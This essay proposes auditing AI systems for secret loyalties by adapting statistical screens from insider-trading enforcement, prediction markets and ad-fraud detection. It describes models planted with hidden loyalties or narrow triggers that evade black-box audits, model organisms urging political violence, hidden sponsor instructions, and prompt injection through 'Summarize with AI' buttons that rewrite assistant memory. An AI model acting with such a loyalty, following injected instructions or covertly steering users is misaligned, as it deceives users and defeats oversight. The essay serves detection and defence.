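# Who-benefits analysis: auditing AI systems with methods from market surveillance

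## What is who-benefits analysis, and why apply it to AI?

Who-benefits analysis looks for hidden wrongdoing by testing whether identifiable parties gain more than they would from an honest process. Market regulators, advertising networks and procurement authorities reason this way when they cannot observe the wrongdoing but can see who profits. Auditors might use the same reasoning to detect an AI system that secretly favours a company, a government or a person.

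Suppose the staff of a large firm ask an AI assistant which of ten cloud-hosting suppliers to use. All ten charge the same and perform equally well, so an even-handed assistant would recommend each of them in about 10% of its answers. This assistant recommends one of them in 12%. Each of those answers gives sensible reasons, and a reviewer who read any of them would find nothing to object to. In 100 answers, the favoured supplier would get 12 recommendations instead of the expected 10, and nobody could tell that anything was wrong, because chance typically moves the count by about 3 in either direction. In 10,000 answers, it would get 1,200 instead of 1,000, while chance typically moves the count by about 30. If the answers are independent of one another, chance would essentially never produce a difference that large, but the count alone doesn't show what caused it.

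### The reasoning in three steps

To pursue the case, an auditor would estimate what each party should gain, measure what it actually gains, and ask whether a link to the decision-maker explains the difference.

This estimate of what a party would gain from an honest process is called the *baseline*. It was easy to estimate in the invented case because the suppliers were identical. Real suppliers differ, and estimating the baseline for them is most of the difficulty. One option is to put the same prompts to other AI models, known as *reference models*. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, do this with models from several providers and measure how far the target's answers differ from the rest. They do not assume that the reference models are unbiased, and they state that their test finds relative deviation and cannot establish intent.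 Economists who study whether online marketplaces favour their own goods use another method, described in *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision* (2026). They regress a product's sales or exposure on whether the platform owns it, control for the features they can observe, and treat a positive remainder as favouritism, though that remainder also includes any merit they did not observe.

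Measuring the gain is simpler, provided the auditor decides beforehand what counts as a gain, such as recommendations, contracts, money or flattering descriptions. The *abnormal gain* is the observed gain minus the baseline, here 12% − 10% = 2 percentage points.

Then comes the link. In a stock market it is usually access to news before the public has it, which is why a unit of the US Securities and Exchange Commission looks for people with repeated, well-timed trades ahead of corporate announcements, as Fortune (2016) reported. With an AI system the auditor would look for a route by which the party could have shaped the model's behaviour, such as a stake in the developer, an employee with access to training, or a contract with the company that runs the assistant. Until such a route turns up, the supplier is only a *beneficiary*, a party that gains from the system's outputs whether or not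 it arranged the gain. A *principal* is the party whose interests somebody has made the system serve in secret. (Lawyers use the word almost the other way round: in agency law the principal is the person an agent openly works for, which for a shopping assistant would be the shopper.)

The counting therefore works as a *screen*, a statistical test that selects cases for investigation but does not prove guilt. Each selected case is a *flag*. According to the OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022), competition authorities mostly use screens to open investigations or to decide which to pursue first, and a screen is rarely sufficient proof of a breach.

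The *candidate list* contains the parties the auditor tests as possible principals. The longer it is, the more innocent parties will cross any given threshold by chance. The auditor runs the same test on a *matched control*, a party similar to the suspect. A *black-box audit* uses only a model's inputs and outputs. That is enough access to estimate baselines and count gains, so outsiders could do both for a commercial model. Finding the link generally requires facts from outside the model, such as who owns what and who paid whom.

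### Four sources of favouritism

The supplier's extra 200 recommendations could have come about in at least four ways, and they call for different responses.

The most alarming case is a *secret loyalty*, which is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately put into a model, to advance a principal's interests. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, listed hard-to-detect secret loyalties among the factors that could let a small group seize power. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, name hostile states and executives at AI companies as possible principals. Their definition requires secrecy. If a developer instructs a model to promote the developer's products and publishes that instruction, the loyalty is overt, and customers and regulators can respond to it.

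*Undisclosed payment* is more ordinary. The company that runs the assistant takes a fee from a supplier and steers users toward that supplier's products. To do this, it may need only an instruction that users never see. Models seem to comply readily. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that most models put the company first in many situations where its revenue conflicted with the user's interest. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product 83% of the time, even though it was almost twice as expensive as the alternative. In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) note that developers and deployers in the United States are not required to disclose such conflicts of interest. They doubt that lawsuits would fill the gap, since users cannot see the steering and usually lose little by it.

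In *manipulation by outsiders*, the developer and the deployer may both be innocent. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. A click opens the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt that asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days of reviewing links in email, Microsoft's researchers found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, all of them real businesses. In their illustration, which is close to the case above, a finance chief commits millions to a cloud supplier on the advice of an assistant whose memory one of these buttons had altered weeks before. The 50 prompts are attempts, and Microsoft says their success varied between assistants and over time. An auditor who tested a fresh copy of the assistant would miss this favouritism, because it is stored in the assistant's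 memory for the users who clicked.

Outsiders can also influence a model through the material it reads. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) had three commercial models choose between a well-known skincare brand and an invented one with identical specifications. The models chose the invented brand about 4% of the time, but 73% of the time when its description included authority-style claims, such as a made-up clinical trial.

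The low starting figure shows the last source, *accidental favouritism*, a tendency to favour some party that arose from training without anyone intending it. In another of Chu and Hou's experiments, the models saw ten products with the same price, rating, review count and ingredients. One carried a real brand name and nine carried invented names. An unbiased choice would favour the real brand 10% of the time, but it won all 670 valid trials, with every model, in both English and Chinese. The preference did little more than break ties, though. Chu and Hou estimate that a rating advantage of 0.075 stars is enough for an unknown rival to win half the time. The preference could have arisen without anyone arranging it, because the models recognised only one name and had no other basis for choosing.

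That result also shows how much the abnormal gain depends on the baseline. If the brands are assumed to have equal merit, the famous brand's abnormal gain is 90 percentage points, which is about the maximum possible. The gain is zero when the other two models are the baseline, because they favoured the same brand just as completely. Comparing a model with reference models therefore removes the unintended biases they share. This helps an auditor looking for a planted loyalty, but it hides a shared bias against small brands. The comparison also doesn't remove an unintended bias found in only one model. For example, Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. It looked like a loyal model from outside, though its developer, xAI, called the behaviour unintended.

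### How secret loyalties vary

Kwon and colleagues sort secret loyalties along two dimensions, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. *Activation breadth* is how widely the loyalty takes effect. At the narrow end it waits for a trigger that the attacker has defined, such as a password; at the broad end the model continually judges from context whether there is an opening. *Action-space breadth* is how freely the model chooses what to do, from a single action fixed in advance to whatever it judges would help the principal most. For the cloud supplier, the four corners might look like this:

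| | Attacker fixes the action | Model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow activation** | When a request contains a certain project code, the model recommends the supplier | When the code appears, the model does whatever would help: praises the supplier, finds fault with rival bids, drafts requirements that only the supplier meets |
| **Broad activation** | The model leans towards the supplier whenever anyone asks about hosting | In every conversation the model judges whether and how it could help the supplier |

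A loyalty's *activation condition* is the set of circumstances in which it affects what a model does. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, define a narrow secret loyalty as a measurable rise, relative to the baseline, in the probability of outputs that favour the principal, which occurs only when the activation condition holds. They also built *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known hidden behaviour so that they can test audits on them. Theirs encouraged users towards extreme acts that would help one particular politician, if the users already held views pointing that way. As matched controls, they repeated an audit with four other politicians in that politician's place.

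Who-benefits analysis is weaker against loyalties that activate narrowly, but it looks most attractive against those that leave the model free to choose its actions. A loyalty that takes effect in one conversation in a thousand can add at most a tenth of a percentage point to the principal's overall share, however strong it is. Kwon's *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* compares secret loyalties with backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and ties to a trigger. An attacker who plants an ordinary backdoor specifies the behaviour, so a defender can search for a link between it and the trigger. With a broad loyalty, the attacker specifies only a goal and the model works out the actions, so the defender has no particular bad output to look for. The actions may have nothing in common except the party they help, but an auditor can still look for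 their effect by measuring that party's gains.

### What single answers cannot show

Most checks on AI outputs examine one answer at a time for harm or falsehood. This works well enough when the hidden behaviour is obviously harmful. A reviewer who saw Lamerton and Roger's model urging someone to political violence would not need statistics to spot the problem. But when a model favours one competent supplier, each recommendation is harmless on its own, and the favouritism exists only across the whole set of answers.

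An experiment on loan decisions shows that such a pattern can be small and well disguised. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave models pairs of applications that differed in one respect and compared the decisions. With Claude Sonnet 4, a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation shifted approvals by 3.7 percentage points in favour of minority religions over 2,500 inputs, a difference that would arise by chance about once in a million times. The bias was not evident from the model's written reasons. In one pair, the model called the same debt-to-income ratio a decisive problem when it rejected the application and an acceptable risk when it approved it. Where the decision flipped, the model cited religion as a factor in only 12.4% of responses. This favouritism looks accidental, and it benefits a group instead of a company, but a loyal model's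 answers could show the same pattern.

People on the receiving end do no better. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had about 2,000 readers choose an e-book, most of them with help from a chatbot. They marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so the baseline was 20%. When they told the chatbot to push the sponsored books and hide that it was doing so, readers chose one 40.7% of the time. Only 14.6% of those readers reported noticing any bias. The researchers could see it by adding up the choices, because the excess over the baseline was more than eight times the standard error.

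Salvi and colleagues knew which choices to count because they had picked the sponsored books themselves. No auditor will have that advantage. Someone with the same transcripts but no list of sponsored books would have to guess which books, publishers or authors to count. The experiment also tested ordinary search results with sponsored books moved towards the top. Readers using those results chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance, so there was almost no benefit to measure.

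### A proposal built from existing parts

Who-benefits analysis is a proposed audit procedure, not an established one. It combines methods already used for other purposes: screens from competition enforcement, regressions from studies of online marketplaces, reference models from chatbot audits, and paired inputs from bias research. Each method has a record in its own field, but that record does not guarantee that the method will detect a planted loyalty, whose designer may know about all of them.

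The published proposals closest to who-benefits analysis would test a model against a list of possible principals. Kwon suggests probing for loyalty to one plausible principal after another, because only a limited number of actors would be able and willing to plant such a loyalty. Banerjee's *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* recommends much the same. Both start from a suspect and build scenarios in which a loyal model would give itself away. Who-benefits analysis can instead start from an unexplained gain, although an auditor still needs some list of parties who might gain. Kwon acknowledges that checking for loyalty to one principal takes a suite of tests across different contexts and some way to tell systematic favouritism from noise, whereas checking a suspected backdoor trigger takes one input and a look at the output.

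## How do regulators trace insider trading from unusual profits?

Someone who learns of a takeover before the public can buy the target company's shares and sell them at a profit when the news comes out. The purchase looks like any other, and regulators rarely see anyone pass on the secret. But they can work out how much the news moved the price, who bought beforehand, and whether any of those buyers knew somebody with access to the information. Insider trading is therefore probably the best-developed case of who-benefits analysis.

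### Measuring what the news was worth

The standard tool is the *event study*, which compares a share's return around an announcement with the return it would normally have had. In the simplest version, the *market model*, the daily abnormal return is

AR = R − (a + b × Rm)

where R is the share's return that day and Rm is the market's. The constants a and b come from a regression over an earlier period: b measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and a is its usual return when the market is flat. That period has to end well before the announcement, because a leak inside it would distort the baseline.

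An invented company has a = 0 and b = 1.2. On the day before a takeover announcement, its shares rise 3% while the market rises 0.5%. The model predicts a rise of 0.6%, so the abnormal return is 2.4%. On the day of the announcement, the shares rise 25% and the market rises 1%, which gives an abnormal return of 23.8%. The next day, the shares and the market both fall 0.5%. The model predicts a fall of 0.6%, so the abnormal return is 0.1%. The sum over the three days, the *cumulative abnormal return*, is 26.3%. If the share's unexplained daily movements have a standard deviation of 2%, their sum over three ordinary days has a standard deviation of about 3.5%. The 26.3% return is far larger than that, so the announcement clearly mattered.

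Investigators can then calculate the abnormal gain on earlier trades, which is the profit that the market's movement doesn't explain. Someone who bought $50,000 of shares just before those three days had an abnormal gain of roughly $13,000. A lucky guesser could gain as much as someone with inside information, so researchers also look at what people bought, how much, and how close to the news.

### Options trading before takeovers

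A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price before a set date. When the fixed price is above the share's current price, the option is cheap and will probably expire worthless, unless something like a takeover makes the share price jump. This makes the option attractive to anyone who knows that a takeover is coming.

Augustin, Brenner and Subrahmanyam (2017), in *Informed Options Trading prior to Takeover Announcements*, applied the event study to trading volume instead of returns. For 1,859 US takeovers from 1996 to 2012, they estimated each target's normal option volume from the period between 90 and 30 days before the announcement, allowing for overall option volume, market volatility and share returns. They then added up the excess volume over the last 30 days before the announcement. In 467 deals (25%), call volume was above the prediction at the 5% significance level.

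A well-calibrated test at that level should flag about 5% of companies where there was no leak. This one flagged 13–14% of matched controls, companies whose shares had behaved similarly but that were not takeover targets. On that comparison, around half of the 467 flags might have appeared without any leak. Abnormal call volume was still much higher for the targets, averaging 11,145 contracts compared with 1,011 for their closest matches.

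Augustin and colleagues then checked each deal for innocent explanations. News or rumours had preceded only 40 of the 467. No registered company insider had reported trading the target's options in those 30 days. After they also excluded deals with activist investor filings or unusual trading in the shares themselves, 236 remained without a public explanation.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had brought insider-trading cases over 24 of those 236 deals. It had brought cases over 43 of the 467 flagged deals, about 9%, compared with about 8% of all takeovers in the sample, so flagged deals were hardly more likely than takeovers in general to end in litigation. Either the SEC was missing most of the insider trading or many of the flagged deals involved none, and trading data alone isn't enough to tell which. In IR Impact's *Shining a light on insider trading during M&A* (2014),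 Augustin called the result a red flag but cautioned that some of the traders could have been making "educated guesses". Ahern (2017) was less careful in *Information networks*, citing an earlier version of the study as an estimate that *illegal* insider trading precedes 25% of merger announcements.

### Backdated stock options

Companies often pay executives in options to buy the company's own shares, usually at the price on the day of the grant. The lower the price that day, the more the options are worth. *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?* (Heron and Lie, 2006) investigated whether companies were choosing the grant date afterwards, picking a day when the price had been low.

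For 1,647 option grants to chief executives between January 2000 and August 2002, the shares lost 5.61% in the 30 trading days up to the grant and gained 3.67% in the 30 days after it, relative to a model that uses three factors instead of the market alone. Chance could not plausibly produce these abnormal returns, but a board that expected good news might have granted the options just before it came out.

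A rule change let Heron and Lie separate the two explanations. From 29 August 2002, the SEC required executives to report grants within two business days, which left little time to choose a grant date in hindsight. Boards with foresight could still have timed grants as before. But in the comparable companies, the fall before the grant shrank to 1.03% and the rise afterwards to 0.99%. The pattern disappeared for grants reported within a day and was strongest for those reported latest.

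The gain shrank when the opportunity to cheat did, which is better evidence of cheating than a large abnormal gain alone. An auditor of an AI system would want a similar comparison, perhaps between versions of a model trained before and after a suspect had access to it.

Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, estimated how common the practice was, using 39,888 grants at 7,774 companies. For each grant, they subtracted the return over the 20 trading days before it from the return over the 20 days after. With honest dates, about half of these differences should be negative. Suppose a fraction p of the grants are manipulated and all of those show a positive difference. The fraction of negative differences is then q = 0.5 × (1 − p), so p = 1 − 2q. They estimated p at 13.6%, which means about 43% of the differences were negative.

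They checked the baseline by assigning the same companies random dates a few months away, and 48% of the differences were positive, close enough to half. They also applied the formula to grants reported within a day, which were nearly impossible to backdate, and got 0.3%.

An estimated 29.2% of companies, or about 2,270, had manipulated a grant at some point, but by March 2007 only 257 had announced internal reviews or come under federal investigation. The formula can't identify the rest because it estimates how many grants were manipulated, not which ones. A case against a particular company needs evidence of how it chose the date. In its 2003 complaint against Peregrine Systems, for example, the SEC alleged that an administrator had looked back over the period between quarterly board meetings for the day with the lowest price.

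### Starting from the trader

The SEC traditionally began with a security. After a merger announcement, its staff looked for people who had traded that company's shares suspiciously. The SEC's Market Abuse Unit developed a "trader-based" approach after 2010, which looks for repeated, well-timed trades across unrelated stocks. Daniel Hawke, a former chief of the unit, contrasts the two approaches in *SEC Data Analysis in Insider Trading Investigations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019). The unit's staff also look for groups of traders who may share a source. Their software, ARTEMIS, draws on about 10 billion stock and option trades. The SEC does not disclose how it ranks them.

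A run of well-timed trades is much stronger evidence than a single one, but not as strong as it first appears. Suppose that 2% of trading days come just before a price-moving announcement and that a trader makes ten purchases on random days. The chance that exactly k of them fall on such days is

C(10, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(10 − k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k purchases out of ten. Adding this up from k = 4 to k = 10 gives about 3 in 100,000. That would be striking in somebody already under suspicion for another reason. A regulator who searches the records of a million traders, however, should expect about 30 of them to manage it by luck. If ten real insiders had the same record, three-quarters of the flags would be false.

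The number of lucky traders also depends heavily on the 2%:

| Chance that a purchase falls just before an announcement | Lucky traders per million with at least 4 hits in 10 | With at least 5 hits in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 30 | fewer than 1 |
| 4% | about 440 | about 22 |

People who follow takeover rumours or like to buy before scheduled earnings reports might well hit such days 4% of the time without inside information. Doubling the rate multiplies the number of innocent flags by more than 14. Requiring five hits removes most of them, but it also misses any insider who received only four tips.

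A link between the trader and a source helps far more. Suppose the same law firm advised on the deals behind all four well-timed purchases. If twenty firms each handle 5% of deals, the chance that four unrelated deals share a firm is 20 × 0.05⁴, or about 1 in 8,000, so it is very unlikely that any of the 30 lucky traders would show this pattern. Investigators do have to count how many kinds of link they try, because each additional kind, such as a shared bank, auditor or former employer, makes a coincidental match more likely.

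Hawke describes a case that depended on this kind of link. Fei Yan, who was married to an associate at a corporate law firm, traded ahead of two deals the firm was working on. According to the SEC, Yan had searched the internet for "how sec detect unusual trade" and used a brokerage account in a different name. SEC staff found profitable trades in deals advised by one law firm and traced them to Yan. Two hits would not have been enough by themselves to suspect Yan, since under the assumptions above, about 16,000 traders in a million would have at least two hits in ten by luck.

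The trader-based approach started only a minority of the SEC's insider-trading cases, at least in its early years. Fortune counted nine by 2016, about 7% of those the SEC had brought since 2014. More of the SEC's investigations began with referrals from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the brokerage industry's own regulator.

### How tips travel

The link is often less visible than a law firm's client list. Ahern read the documents from insider-trading cases that the SEC and the Department of Justice filed between 2009 and 2013, and reconstructed who had told whom. The cases covered 183 networks, in which 622 people shared 1,139 tips and made $928 million. The stocks returned 35% on average over the roughly 21 trading days between the original leak and the announcement.

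Of the 461 pairs in which one person tipped another, 23% were relatives, 35% were friends and 35% were business associates. The median distance between the two people was 26 miles. No trading database contains most of these relationships.

In March 2007, a credit analyst at the bank UBS learned at work that another company would acquire the software maker Kronos. The analyst told a friend, who told a roommate's cousin the same day. The news then passed through friends and former colleagues to a group that made $2.9 million in nine days. The members of this group had no obvious connection with Kronos, so an investigator who checked only for direct ties would have cleared them.

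Ahern's sample contains only people the authorities caught, so it may reflect how they investigate as much as how insiders behave. Ahern infers that it under-represents small, opportunistic traders. The sample would also miss most people who traded in a related company instead of trading the target's shares.

### Prediction markets

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that typically pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Polymarket, one of the two largest such markets, records its trades on a public blockchain, so academics can monitor trading themselves. They can see every trade but not always who made it, because the accounts are digital wallets that don't have to be linked to a name.

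In the hours before the US and Israel struck Iran on 28 February 2026, six newly created wallets bought contracts on a strike by that date and made about $1.2 million in total. One placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price implied a 17% chance of a strike. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) uses the episode to introduce a screen of more than 93,000 Polymarket markets. The screen combines five signals for each wallet-market pair: bet size relative to other people's bets, bet size relative to the trader's own bets, profitability, timing, and how one-sided the trading was. It flagged 210,718 pairs, with a win rate of 69.9% and an estimated $143 million in anomalous profit.

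The win rate is less impressive than it looks because profitability is one of the five signals, so the flagged bets would have won unusually often even if nobody had known anything. Mitts and Ofir call the $143 million a probable lower bound, since they left out small positions and insiders who kept their bets modest. But some of the total presumably belongs to lucky traders, which would make it too high. Mitts calls the analysis "just a statistical screen" in Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, and he and Ofir acknowledge that they cannot rule out coincidence or see a trader's other positions.

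A second group, Gómez-Cram and colleagues, tested more directly whether profits came from luck. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes their analysis of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts. They kept the events, prices, bet sizes and timing of each account's trades, and randomised only whether it had bought or sold. They repeated this 10,000 times to estimate what the account might have earned by choosing sides at random. They classed an account as a skilled winner if its real profit beat at least 95% of the simulations, and 3.14% of accounts qualified.

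A 5% threshold lets through about one unskilled trader in twenty, so the size of that group is weak evidence of skill. Stronger evidence is that 44% of the skilled accounts qualified again when the researchers tested them on events held back from the first round. According to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket*, only 12% of the most profitable accounts passed the test, so an investigator who started with the biggest winners would mostly have been examining lucky traders.

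As Nechepurenko points out, the test also cannot distinguish someone with military secrets from someone who is skilled at betting on basketball. It requires at least ten events, so it excludes wallets opened for a single bet, though an insider with one secret would probably trade that way. Gómez-Cram and colleagues used a separate rule for such wallets and flagged 1,950 new accounts that concentrated on one event and then became inactive. Nobody has reported what fraction of them belonged to insiders.

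Nechepurenko's own method scores the contract instead of the trader. The *information leakage score* is the share of a contract's total price movement that came before the public news:

(price at the news − opening price) / (final price − opening price)

A contract that opened at 10 cents, stood at 55 cents when the news broke and paid out $1 would score 0.5. Investigators could use the score to look for secrets that leaked, although rumours and good guesses would also raise it, and it doesn't help identify who was trading.

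One case has an identified suspect. On 23 April 2026, federal prosecutors charged Gannon Van Dyke, a US Army master sergeant, with using classified information about the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, to make $409,881 on Polymarket. It was the first federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market. The rule for new accounts had flagged three wallets that traded on that operation, and the profit of the largest matched the indictment to the dollar. The match is encouraging, but it is one success among 1,950 flags. According to Mitts, a personal email address made Van Dyke unusually easy to trace.

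Patterns across bets can sometimes suggest a source even when the traders are anonymous. Sethi, in *Trading on Violence*, points to suspicious bets on the earnings of several companies that share an auditor. That resembles the law-firm link in the Yan case, but investigators would still need to find out who owned the wallets.

### The records behind a case

Four things make it possible to trace insider trading in ordinary stock markets. Time stamps show whether a purchase came before the news. Market prices show the size of every gain. Account identities let investigators connect one person's trades across several brokers. Legal powers let them demand the phone records, emails and employment histories that could establish a link. Polymarket's time stamps and prices are public, and researchers have used them to produce hundreds of thousands of flags for suspicious trading. But identities and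 records of who knew what are scarce, and without them a flag seldom becomes a case. Even a very suspicious trade can have an innocent explanation, as investigators have found after terrorist attacks.

In the United States, the main record of trading is the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that tracks trades across the stock and options markets. At present, 29 exchanges and associations are responsible for it, and the industry pays for it. On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed changing how it is run and funded, according to Newsfile's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the SEC would own and operate the database, Congress would fund it, and exchanges and brokers would keep reporting substantially the same data. The existing arrangement remains in place while the SEC takes comments,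 which are due by 25 January 2027.

An outside auditor of an AI system would start with less than a regulator has. The auditor could record when it asked each question and what the system answered, but a recommendation has no market price, and a private auditor cannot force a developer to hand over its emails.

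## How do advertising networks trace fraud from who gets paid?

Advertising networks usually pay websites by the click, which gives site owners a reason to fake clicks. A network can rarely tell from a single click whether it is fake, just as a regulator can't tell from a single share purchase whether the buyer had inside information. But the network knows which site earned money from each click, so it can look for sites that earn suspiciously large amounts.

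### From the advertiser to the website

An advertising network such as Google AdSense connects advertisers with *publishers*, the websites and apps that show adverts. When someone clicks an advert, the browser contacts the network, which logs the advert, the publisher and the user, then forwards the browser to the advertiser's page. The advertiser pays the network for the click, and the network typically passes 70% to the publisher.

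*Click-spam* is a click that the advertiser pays for although the user did not intend to visit its page. Some of it comes from malware that clicks on adverts in the background, and some comes from people whom a page has tricked or confused into clicking. Publishers can gain from click-spam, and so can advertisers and ad networks. *Measuring and Fingerprinting Click-Spam in Ad Networks* points out that an advertiser can direct click-spam at a competitor's adverts to waste the competitor's money. The network also earns its share of the payment for any click-spam it fails to block, though it risks its reputation.

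Advertising networks traditionally wrote a new filter for each attack after an advertiser complained. This could leave fraud running for months, and attackers learned to avoid the filters. One network of infected computers, TDL4, clicked on ads only once a day from each internet address to stay below the filters' thresholds.

### ViceROI: looking for publishers that earn too much

Dave, Guha and Zhang (2013), in *ViceROI*, designed a screen that ignores how the clicks are produced. They reasoned that click-spammers risk legal penalties, so fraud has to pay better than honest publishing to be worth it. This is plausible but a little too strong, because someone who can't attract readers would earn almost nothing from honest publishing and might commit fraud for ordinary returns.

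The network can't see what a publisher spends, so ViceROI uses revenue per user as a proxy for return on investment. Underground markets set the price of bots and cheap labour, so a click-spammer can increase profit only by getting more clicks out of each user or directing the clicks to more expensive adverts, both of which raise revenue per user.

The comparison works as follows:

1. For each publisher, ViceROI adds up the revenue from each user's clicks and takes the logarithm.
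2. It sorts these values from lowest to highest and keeps 100 evenly spaced points, known as quantiles.
3. It averages the corresponding points for about ten publishers that the network trusts. This is the baseline.
4. It adds up the differences between the publisher's points and the baseline's, and flags the publisher if the total is too large.

In symbols, ViceROI flags a publisher if

|q₁ − b₁| + |q₂ − b₂| + … + |q_N − b_N| > N × τ

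where q is the publisher's value at each point, b is the baseline's, N is the number of points and τ is the average difference that the network tolerates.

The logarithm matters because publishers range in size from personal blogs to multi-billion-dollar companies. On a logarithmic scale, revenue per user fell within a narrow range for all the honest publishers that Dave and colleagues had checked by hand, which included a search engine, several blogs, a shop and a job-listings site.

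Here is an invented example with four points instead of 100:

| Position among the publisher's users | Baseline revenue per user | Suspect's revenue per user | Difference in log₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | $0.10 | $0.10 | 0 |
| Lower middle | $0.30 | $0.40 | 0.12 |
| Upper middle | $1 | $10 | 1 |
| Highest | $3 | $30 | 1 |

The differences add up to 2.12. If τ is 0.3, the threshold is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, so ViceROI flags the publisher. The network then stops charging for clicks from users in the upper half, where the differences exceed τ. The lower half looks normal, as it might if the publisher had mixed real visitors with bots. The formula ignores the direction of the differences, so a publisher that earned unusually little could also cross the threshold, although the premise gives no reason to suspect such a publisher.

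To set τ, the network first chooses an acceptable false-positive rate. ViceROI then tries different values of τ on cases the network has already labelled, and keeps the one that catches the most click-spam within that limit. The network in the study accepted 0.5%, which amounts to giving advertisers one valid click in 200 for free. A false flag therefore costs the network little, but wrongly accusing a company of corrupting an AI system would do much more harm.

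### Results at a real network

Dave and colleagues tested ViceROI on millions of click records from a major advertising network, covering three weeks in January 2013. The network's premium publishers, which had contracts with it, supplied the baseline. The researchers identified spam clicks using the network's own labels and evidence from "bluff ads", nonsensical adverts that hardly anyone would click on purpose.

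At the 0.5% false-positive rate, ViceROI caught 23.6% of the click-spam, and 88.3% of its flags were correct. It caught more clicks than 98% of the network's nearly one hundred existing filters and had a lower false-positive rate than 73% of them. Only one filter performed better overall, and it targeted a single attack from a particular range of internet addresses.

Those figures imply that about 14% of the cases were click-spam. In 1,000 cases, ViceROI would catch about 33 of the 138 bad ones and wrongly flag about 4 of the 862 good ones. If only 1% of cases were bad, the same screen would catch 2 or 3 and wrongly flag about 5, so roughly two-thirds of its flags would be false. Secretly loyal AI systems may well be rarer than click-spam was on this network, in which case a screen for them would need a much lower false-positive rate to be as reliable.

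The 88.3% may also slightly overstate ViceROI's performance. The researchers ran the bluff ads after noticing that ViceROI was flagging many publishers the network had labelled honest. They had good reason to think the labels were wrong, but correcting labels where a screen disagrees with them tends to make the screen look better.

The researchers also checked ViceROI's results by hand, investigating about a hundred of the websites associated with the several hundred publishers it flagged. They found at least six kinds of click-spam and no obvious false positives, though they could not work out how some of the sites operated. Some of the click-spam came from browser plug-ins that inserted adverts into other companies' pages. Some sites bought visitors through cheap adverts and showed them expensive ones, but showed the network's reviewers a page with no adverts. ViceROI had no information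 about any of these techniques.

Some of the flagged businesses would deny doing anything wrong. Two large US internet providers, for example, sent customers who mistyped a web address to a page full of adverts. Companies that redirect searches this way argue that users read the adverts before clicking on them. ViceROI can detect the unusual revenue, but someone still has to decide whether the business behind it is legitimate.

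The paper reports that a large network had deployed several parts of the approach. In UC San Diego's *Countering Click Spam* (2013), a colleague of Dave's credited it with "an immediate major impact", but the release gives no figures. Estimates of how much fraud remains today differ widely. The US Association of National Advertisers (ANA, 2026) put invalid traffic at 0.1% in its benchmark for the second quarter of 2026. Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq (2024), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain*, cite an estimate that fraud consumes nearly a quarter of online advertising spending. The figures cover different advertisers and kinds of fraud, but such a large gap suggests that nobody has a good measure of the fraud that detectors miss.

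### Following payments to a bank

When investigators already know that a business is illegitimate, they can buy something from it and see where the money goes, without needing a baseline. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues did this in *Click Trajectories* (2011) with medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software advertised in spam email. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam between August and October 2010, grouped the shops behind them by sales programme, and placed more than 100 orders.

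The link in one email advertising Viagra led to a web address registered with a Russian company, whose name server was in China and whose web server was in Brazil. The payment page was in Turkey. The customer's bank sent the money to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the pills arrived from India ten days later. An investigator could try to interrupt the sale at any of these steps, but most of the services involved were easy to replace. A new web address cost less than a dollar when bought in bulk, and spammers could choose from thousands of hosting companies and millions of hacked computers.

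There were far fewer banks. Card payments go through a bank that accepts them on the shop's behalf, and the researchers identified that bank for 76 purchases. They found only 13 banks, three of which handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods, weighted by how much spam promoted each programme. The researchers had not bought from every shop, so the 95% figure assumes that shops in the same programme used the same bank. Their purchases supported that assumption, with two small exceptions.

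A new bank account for card payments took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks would knowingly accept such customers. Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders over the next four months and found that many programmes still used the same bank. Those that switched mostly moved to another of the 13, and only one new bank appeared. The researchers proposed that US banks refuse certain card payments to the banks on the list, which could be updated with a few test purchases. They did not test this proposal.

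While ViceROI reveals who is cheating, this method finds a service that many cheats depend on, so that someone can cut off their income without first identifying them. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent might be a shared payment route behind undisclosed sponsorship. But a loyalty that an employee planted for political reasons might involve no payment.

### Public lists of sellers and payees

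Advertisers would also like to know whom they are paying. Networks often resell space through other networks, and fraudsters used to offer space on websites they had nothing to do with. The advertising industry introduced two public files to prevent this. A publisher posts *ads.txt* on its own website to list the accounts that may sell its advertising space. This line comes from the question-and-answer site Quora:

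`google.com, pub-9435010515680227, DIRECT`

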